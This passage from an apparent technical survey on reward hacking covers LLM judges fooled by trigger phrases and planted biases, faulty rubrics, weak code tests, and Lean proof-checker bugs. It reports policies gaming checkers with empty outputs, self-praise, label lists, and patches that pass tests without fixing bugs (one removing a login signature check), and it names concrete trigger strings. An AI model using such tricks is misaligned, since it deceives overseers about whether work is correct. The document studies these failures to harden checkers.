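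A policy can also find such triggers on its own. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu (*AdvJudge-Zero*) in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed when graded by a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. In most of the collapsed runs, the policy settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

### Wrong credits under a rubric

Grading with a rubric involves many small decisions, and a policy can gain reward from errors in any of them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both judges against the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models from different companies. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The stronger judge's figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. These are shares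 of all criteria, so the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmet criteria wrongly credited, is higher.

The researchers then compared saved versions of the policy 25 steps apart. They measured the share of newly credited criteria, weighted as in the rubric, that every panel member rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

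The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise because a policy that has learned most of what it can earns few new genuine ones, so the rise doesn't prove that the policy was increasingly targeting the judge's mistakes. But under the weak judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end. Each set-up was run only once, though larger policies trained with the weak medical judge showed the same rise in wrong credits.

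The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion, as with the rash and confusion. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportions were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single claims might therefore help with any judge, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

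### Which biases a policy finds

Real judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time. One judge marked each output against its rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the output had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the gap between the two rewards and the feature's frequency in high-scoring outputs had both passed set thresholds.

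They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two tasks. Six of the eight runs led to hacking:

| Rewarded feature | Task | Association with success | Hacking began, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Specific words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
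| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

The association is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that successful outputs had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. Policies tended to exploit a feature sooner when it already accompanied successful outputs, probably because training reinforced the two together. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, and a stronger association didn't always mean earlier exploitation.

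The policy didn't start hacking the reward in the runs that rewarded blessing phrases in instruction following or a fixed format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that both features were too rare for the policy to find in the time available, so it might have found them in a longer run. When the policy did exploit a bias, its performance could drop sharply. Training without an added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

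### Why a second judge may not help

Like an ensemble of reward models, a panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If nine judges each err 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they all err on the same outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Under the standard formula for equally correlated votes, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between each pair. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A method from another study beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

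A judge kept out of training and used only to check the results has the same weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge and used its preferences to train smaller judges, which then supplied the reward. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason before grading soon learned to hack them. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold-standard judge too, but they did so by learning to write adversarial outputs that also deceived other judges on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. According to Gupta and Joshi, one such policy won 89.6% of comparisons in the benchmark's creative-writing category.

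The gold-standard judge wasn't fully independent, since the smaller judges were trained on its preferences and could have picked up its blind spots. Those shared blind spots can't explain why judges outside the experiment also overrated the outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could have similar blind spots, although its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders typically agree with each other.

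### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric itself by having the frontier panel compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

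The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and judges without a rubric have biases too. HealthBench can't resolve the question either, because about three-quarters of its weight also rewards presence.

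A stronger judge cut the fall in overall quality by about half in medicine and by more in science, but did not eliminate it. Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey changed the rubrics instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and co-authors, policies trained on rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, by Yang Zhou and co-authors, reversing the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less harm. Omissions may do more harm when the missing criteria all concern the same thing, such as factual accuracy.

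*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly dropping some rubric criteria at each training step and scoring all rollouts for a prompt on those that remain. This makes it harder for the policy to score well with a fixed template, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric.

### Where judges have worked

Despite these failures, judges can provide a useful training signal. Gupta and Joshi report that in one set of experiments, training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy, while training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made it worse. But as with learned reward models, accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a judge will train a policy. In *Checklists Are Better than Reward Models*, Viswanathan and co-authors used a judge that marked outputs against a checklist for each prompt. This judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on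 RewardBench, a standard test of preference ranking, but it trained better policies, possibly because scoring separate criteria makes rewards vary more across the policy's own outputs.

### Hardening a judge

Developers can also train a judge to reject known triggers. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. The resulting judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and its agreement with human graders remained high. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since the average acceptance rate was 12.6% for the original model and 1.1% for a judge trained on those examples alone. Adding the fragments made more difference in the worst case, where the acceptance rate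 fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues did not use the judge to train a policy.

Li, Wu and Liu tested judge hardening during reinforcement learning. They searched a judge's output distribution for tokens that would change its verdict, then fine-tuned the judge to resist them. According to Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it across two datasets. A new search against the hardened judges still found tokens that produced false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%. A policy can't inspect the judge's output distribution, so it would have to find those tokens by chance in its own rollouts.

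## Building an exact checker for answers, programs and proofs

An exact checker applies a fixed rule instead of a model's judgement. The phrase "Thought Process:" fooled a model judge, but it earns no reward from a program that compares two numbers. However, a fixed rule can only establish a formal property, such as that a final answer equals a stored one or that a program passes certain tests, so it doesn't check anything else the designers want.

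### Why developers adopted verifiable rewards

The name RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe for open models. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method was originally going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The final name also covers tasks where many different outputs are right but a program can still check them, such as writing code or following precise instructions.

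In 2022 and 2023, projects such as STaR and TRICE had already trained models on whether their reasoning led to the right answer, and others had used code execution or theorem proving as feedback. According to Lambert, these methods either didn't scale or gave up general performance for better mathematics or code. Tülu 3 used ordinary PPO to reward correct answers and maintained performance on a broad set of evaluations. DeepSeek-R1 then popularized the approach.

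The reward took little compute and needed no human annotation. Developers also thought it would be hard to game, and Gupta and Joshi cite resistance to hacking as a reason DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards. Some later accounts made stronger claims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLVR as free of reward-model error except when a wrong solution passes verification, such as a program that exploits weak tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal presents reward hacking as effectively eliminated, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

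### Checking answers

An answer checker first extracts the final answer from the output, usually from a marked place such as a box drawn with a standard typesetting command. It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and other formatting, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer.

Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5." in the box. The full stop may prevent the checker from parsing the number. Even after normalisation removes it, a checker that only compares text will reject the answer because the strings "0.5" and "1/2" differ. A numerical comparison converts both to 0.5 and accepts the answer. For √8 and 2√2, a symbolic comparison can simplify the difference to zero without rounding.

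Choices at each step affect the result. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle in geometry, though a general rule may treat them as different.

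Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. Another study in their survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation were the most common reasons for these mistaken rejections.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured which forms cause the trouble. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction. Any rejection of such a rewrite is an error, and nobody has to adjudicate it. The audit covered four checkers, two of which were configurations of math-verify, a library from Hugging Face. It scored each one only on forms that it is supposed to handle:

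| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser derived from DeepSeekMath's | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation, 50% of failures |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes and parsing errors, all failures |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation, 93% of failures |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation, 74% of failures |

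Adding a full stop or a new line to a correct answer was often enough to get it rejected. Better normalisation would fix most of these failures without more sophisticated algebra. The two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so a published score means little unless both the library and its configuration are reported.

These percentages don't estimate how often a checker rejects correct answers during training, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others. Xin also wrote 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms. Without them, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%.

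The audit found one systematic false positive. The checker in the second row treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one at or above 10,000. The other three checkers rejected all of them. A tolerance makes sense for rounded decimals, but a checker should compare whole numbers exactly.

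Some developers have a small model recheck rejected answers. In one such set-up, this added only 6% to the time per training step, but according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody reported how often the model accepted wrong answers.

Even a perfect comparison leaves the reasoning unchecked. A policy that guesses on a question with four options will be right 25% of the time. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe a subtler case from earlier work, in which the designers wanted a model to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the output labels the examples correctly, so models trained with RLVR often list the labels instead of inferring the rule, and they pass even though the checker makes no mistake about the labels. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on as many as 74% of the hard tasks.

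### Wrong reference answers

If the stored answer is wrong, an exact comparison rejects every right answer and accepts the matching wrong one. Even problems written by experts can have wrong stored answers. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Gupta and Joshi list similar faults elsewhere. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval were wrong, and 62% of a sample of database-query tasks had annotation errors. One research team collected model answers that had been marked wrong to use as false labels, but 16.4% of them were right, because either the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The only remedy that worked for wrong references was to verify the labels again.

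### Checking programs

To check a program, a developer writes tests and runs the program against them in an isolated environment, usually a container with its own files and limits on time and memory. The policy should not be able to read or change the tests, and the training software should read the result from a place the program cannot write to.

Visible or predictable tests encourage solutions that fit only those tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports one patch in a public training set that recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table. Another contained a special case for the exact position the test checked in a nested data structure.

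The developer also has to decide whether to give partial credit. Lambert describes rewards proportional to the number of tests passed, which supply more information when complete success is rare. But a Fibonacci function that just returns its input would pass two of the three tests, for 0 and 1, and receive a reward of 0.67 even though it computes nothing.

A program can pass all the tests without any attempt to cheat. The nth Fibonacci number is close to φⁿ/√5, where φ is the golden ratio, and rounding gives it exactly. Suppose the policy writes this formula with shortened constants, so that fib(n) rounds 1.618ⁿ/2.236 to the nearest whole number:

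| n | Value before rounding | Function returns | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.724 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 54.99 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 | 6,762.4 | 6,762 | 6,765 |

The function passes the three original tests but fails a fourth, for fib(20). A fourth test for fib(12) would have missed the fault, because the function correctly returns 144. Tests need to include inputs on which plausible programs go wrong, and adding more tests of small numbers wouldn't help.

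### Tests that accept wrong programs

Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' measured success by as much as 28.9%. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's samples that a larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of such samples were wrong, so the larger suite had also rejected some correct ones.

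Rajan measured the problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix bugs in real software projects. An attacking model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and tried to write patches that passed without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each successful patch beside the reference patch on further inputs and counted a task as hackable if they behaved differently:

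| Attacking model | Hackable tasks, out of 49 | Different behaviour on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the paper reported a rate of 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, close to the 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi quote. Rajan lowered this rate after finding that three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the real fix. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last column is the stricter measure, since a patch that differs from the reference on some other input may be a legitimate alternative. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

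An attacker is told to look for gaps, whereas a policy in training finds them by chance. Rajan therefore also examined patches that models had submitted as genuine solutions and that developers had kept as training data because they passed the tests. Of 873 such patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from it on an input the bug report described. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. This figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on whether two reviewers had to agree, and no person labelled the cases. The rate was 5.4% in a second dataset and 2.3% in a sample from a third.

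Some of these wrong fixes would matter outside a benchmark. One removed the signature check from a login service, and the tests still passed.

Graders for scientific results were harder to fool. An AI agent with an hour per task fooled none of 61 graders in the Terminal-Bench-Science benchmark. Rajan then corrupted the reference outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or rescaling them, and found that 5 of 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table with every location missing. The agent had not found any of these five faults.

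### Tests that reject right programs

Tests can also reject correct solutions by demanding details that the task never mentioned. Rajan cites two OpenAI audits. The first found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but those roughly 82 faulty tasks alone are about 16% of its 500 tasks. The second audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, were broken.

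The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro then repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. When Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Tests added to catch wrong programs can also reject correct ones. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests failed on the reference patch. Some had simple mistakes such as a wrong import path, and at least one asserted the opposite of the documented behavior. A model judge was little help in identifying which tests worked. Of 42 tests that passed on the reference patch and were judged to block an exploit, 16 let the exploit through.

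Running each test on both patches shows whether it is useful. It should pass on the right patch and fail on the wrong one. Rajan obtained tests that met this standard for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set.

### What the Lean kernel certifies

A proof can cover every input, which no finite set of tests can do. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A person or model usually writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Lean expands these into a proof with every step explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's logical rules. For the Fibonacci task, requiring a proof that the function matches the mathematical definition for every n would rule out both the stored-values function and the one with shortened constants.

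The kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that the kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. Someone has to translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, and a translation error can make the statement impossible to prove or much too easy.

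One of their examples comes from ProverBench, a set of formal mathematics problems. It concerns whole-number solutions of

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy

With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1, and the correct general solution is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The original problem swapped x and u in this formula. The Lean version has the same mistake and also omits the definition of u, so it states that the formula holds for any u and n. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 satisfy the equation and give u = 2. The correct formula then holds with n = 1, but the left side of the benchmark's formula is 1 + 2√3, or about 4.46, instead of 2 + √3, or about 3.73. The formal statement is false, so no policy can earn a reward on it.

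Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If a translator uses natural numbers for a problem about integers, the true statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" becomes false, with a = 2 and b = 3 as a counterexample. This mistake also makes the false statement "a − b is never negative" easy to prove.

A statement can also be vacuous, meaning that its premises contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory premises, so the kernel is correct to accept the proof. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), a Lean-based procedure for checking proofs about a game rejected all 12 invalid proofs planted by researchers. Flagging six vacuous theorems required a separate audit of the statements. Neither step detected mistakes planted in the rules of the game.

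Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five formal benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings. Many variants contain the same problems, and most of the checks only flag suspicious patterns, such as a subtraction that might stop at zero, so the total isn't a count of distinct errors. For 398 findings, the software produced a machine-checked certificate of the fault, such as a counterexample. Defects raise scores when a statement is vacuous and therefore trivial to prove, and lower them when a statement is false and can't be proved.

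Models are not yet reliable at finding or avoiding these errors. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept trying to restructure the proofs until a person found counterexamples to the statements. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for a system that translates answers into Lean before proving them, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

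### Faults in the kernel and the software around it

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The most serious kind lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so such a bug would make any statement provable.

Developers fixed five bugs of this kind in July and August 2026, and AI models helped expose each of them. They fixed the first on 22 July, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits its discovery to Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat already exist.

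The second was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even through comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

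The other three came from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports how the false proofs fared with nanoda, an independent implementation of the kernel:

| Fault in the official kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| The answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Caught both exploits |
| A badly formed term could skip a check on propositions | Accepted the false proof |
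| A memory counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Not affected |

All three need a deliberately constructed input, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them as a concern only when proofs come from an untrusted source. A policy rewarded for every accepted proof counts as untrusted.

The software around the kernel has been a more practical weakness. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let a tactic called `apply?` report success for a proof that had not passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems, depended on this bug. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that an older tool for running Lean interactively also skipped the kernel on some steps and accepted incorrect proofs. In one of Rajan's attacks, a model defined a tactic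 that turned off the kernel's type check.

Compilers are no safer as checkers. Lean's `native_decide` command proves a claim by compiling and running code, so users must trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of False. Even a compiler without bugs accepts incorrect programs, such as the Fibonacci function with shortened constants.

A policy can therefore trick a compiler or a proof checker, but the risk is comparatively low. The known kernel bugs took unusual inputs to trigger, and the developers fixed them quickly. Nanoda didn't have most of these bugs, although it shared one and had another of its own. Updating Lean, however, doesn't fix a mistranslated statement.

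A developer who trains on Lean proofs can reduce the remaining risk by using a patched version of Lean and forbidding native_decide, new axioms and unfinished steps. They can also recheck accepted proofs with an independent kernel. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) also suggests proving the kernel correct or keeping it small enough for people to check. Even then, a certificate depends on Lean's underlying logic being consistent. Mathematicians have good reason to believe it is, but the kernel cannot establish this.

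These limits apply to the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, all written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, which a mathematician can check without following the argument, by confirming that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem and then rerunning the proof on a patched kernel. The others have no Lean proof, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors.

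## What checker errors do to a training run

The harm that a checker's errors do in training depends more on their kind than on their rate. Egashira and colleagues showed this with decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute every right answer. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker, trained two models against each version for up to 500 steps, and tested the results on 500 new sums:

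| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

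The Qwen model scored about 3 points lower when the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but it became almost unable to add when the checker accepted the rare outputs that mentioned "python".

Some checker errors are systematic but confined to a single question. A wrong reference answer, for instance, causes the same error every time that question is graded, but the policy can't learn from it a strategy that earns reward on other questions.

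### Random errors

When errors are random, the speed of learning is roughly proportional to J, and its direction stays the same as long as J is positive. In a test described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Lv and co-authors trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. J averaged 0.2 across all questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With half the questions flipped, J was zero and the model didn't learn.

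Other experiments in the survey found lasting harm. In Lv's own study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. False positives also did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a code-generation experiment with J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

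The effect of checker errors also depends on whether they hit whole groups of rollouts or single ones. When Plesner and co-authors flipped the rewards of up to 15% of groups, the model stayed within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Hard prompts may explain the difference. If all 8 rollouts in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. Flipping each reward with a probability of 10% creates at least one false success in 57% of such groups, and GRPO strongly reinforces these false successes.

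A KL penalty can make the loss from checker errors permanent. The optimum under that penalty multiplies the policy's initial odds of a right output by exp(J/β). If a policy starts out right 10% of the time and β is 0.2, the optimum is 94% right with a perfect checker (J = 1) but only 23% right when J is 0.2, however long training continues. In one set of runs with a KL penalty and a fixed budget, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The penalty wasn't the only cause, since those runs also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

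### Errors the policy can trigger

In Egashira and colleagues' "python" runs, the models wrote Python-like code instead of just adding the word to their usual working. They couldn't run the code, so they made up its output, in one case giving −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Models trained with the "Certainly" trigger put that word first and then worked through the sum normally. Their accuracy stopped improving once the checker accepted nearly everything, but they kept their ability to do arithmetic.

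To predict which triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to outputs containing it. If half the outputs in a group are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in three right outputs and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of +0.5. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

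| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at first. Phrases associated with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common, but rare ones dropped out of use and did no harm. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

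A policy that rarely writes the trigger phrase may learn to solve the problem before training reinforces the phrase much, because the trigger gives the largest advantage early on. A wrong output with the trigger beats the average reward by 0.8 when 20% of outputs receive a reward, but by only 0.1 when 90% do.

Gupta and Joshi summarize these results with a single predictor, the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The product correctly gives common triggers more weight, but it doesn't rank the four outcomes. "Let me verify" has a product of −0.008 and did the least harm, while the two phrases with positive products did more harm. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, which fits their data better.

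A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When the checker accepted "python" outputs 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it was close to normal. This is probably because, at 50%, a wrong output with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, which is below the group's mean once the policy solves more than half the problems. Conditional advantage can't explain this, because it is calculated from the true reward and doesn't change with the trigger's success rate.

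The effect of checker errors also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other models did not harm it. But accepting near misses made it collapse at most tolerances, while the other two models only reached a plateau. A larger model is not necessarily safer, since OLMo3-32B showed the same delays, plateaus and collapse as the smaller models.

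Systematic false negatives did less harm. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. False negatives that occur naturally can still lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

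Occasional use of a perfect checker helped more against plateaus than against collapse. Using it once every 10 steps was enough to delay a run that would otherwise have plateaued, rather than leave it stuck, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

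Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers deliberately, but a policy can also find accidental gaps in a checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for the rule that decides which ones travel east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

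Helff and colleagues' second checker renames the trains and cars before testing the rule, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one against each checker, and scored each copy with both checkers. For the copy trained against the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Its training reward then kept climbing while its score with renamed trains levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained against the renaming checker.

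The same test on finished models suggests that longer training and more reasoning make the shortcut more common. Olmo-3-32B never used it in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium and more than 80 times at high. Some answers hid the list inside what looked like a general rule.

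The models without RLVR took no shortcuts, but they differ from the others in many ways, and Helff and colleagues had to assume how the closed models were trained. The two training runs are better evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, though they used one kind of puzzle and one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Errors the policy cannot trigger

Ordinary gaps in test suites may do much less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate suite with about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

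The original tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected ability. When the larger suite scored both versions of the model on new tasks, the version trained on the larger suite did only 0.20 points better, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. But both versions had gained only 1.6 to 2.9 points from training, so a loss of 0.75 would still be a sizeable share of the benefit.

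An audit of all 2,821 wrongly accepted programs found that about 48% had real bugs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest failed the larger suite for other reasons, such as faulty tests. The result therefore doesn't mean that the wrongly accepted programs were correct. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger suite, so all the positive advantage went to failing programs.

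Even so, the policy didn't learn to produce more wrongly accepted programs. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 buggy programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one that passed the checker. Untrained models also made the same kinds of mistake. Right and wrong accepted programs in the same group earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor the wrong ones. Two other small models gave similar results, and Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps either.

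The one sign of local damage was on new tasks whose original tests had gaps, where the Qwen model trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind. Five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, which didn't replicate cleanly in the other models.

Wrong reference answers did more harm than random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors reinforce answers the model already tends to give, so they don't average out as random errors do. A method for correcting random errors failed on them even when it was given the true error rate.

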